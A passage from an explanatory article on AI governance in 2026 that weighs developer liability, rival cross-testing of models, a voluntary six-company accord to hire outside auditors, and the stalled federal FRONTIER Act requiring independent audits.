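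Developers can be liable too, and OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to want an auditor who finds problems early. But a developer that fears lawsuits may also want as little as possible in writing, since a critical audit report would give plaintiffs strong evidence. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by giving some legal credit to companies that commission a thorough audit and fix the problems the auditor finds.

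Musk has suggested another check, in which rival companies test each other's models before release, according to *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026). Rivals have the necessary skills and little incentive to overlook problems. However, two companies that test each other could agree to be lenient, and no developer would let a competitor read its whistleblowers' case files or the minutes of its release decisions. The idea might help with testing models, but it won't work for auditing internal risk management.

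### The case for a voluntary accord

The signatories present the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and Amodei said that ways to address AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

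Speed is the best argument for the accord. If the companies keep their word, all six will have an outside auditor about three months after signing, while lawmakers in most places are still debating whether to require one. The companies can also try different kinds of audit before a law fixes the details, but others can learn from those audits only if they are published, not just read by the directors.

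Trump defended self-policing by saying that AI models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into them. This is a fair point about testing models, but an auditor doesn't need to understand a neural network to find out who approved the restart of a test. Huang said that innovation and safety do not conflict, but on the day he signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had put the release schedule ahead of two employees' safety warning. Companies need independent auditors because such conflicts do occur and the people involved have a stake in the outcome.

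### The federal audit bill

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI supports parts of the bill. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, endorsed those parts at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. OpenAI had backed state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside audits.

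Such a law could make audits compulsory across the country, which the accord can't do. How much it would help with internal risk management depends on what the auditors have to examine. If they only test models, they could miss that a staff warning was ignored or that nobody had the authority to order a stop.

The bill's prospects look poor. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation and that Congress was at an impasse, and the bill has shown no public sign of progress since. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't become law by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The six companies should have hired their auditors by that time, under rules they chose themselves.
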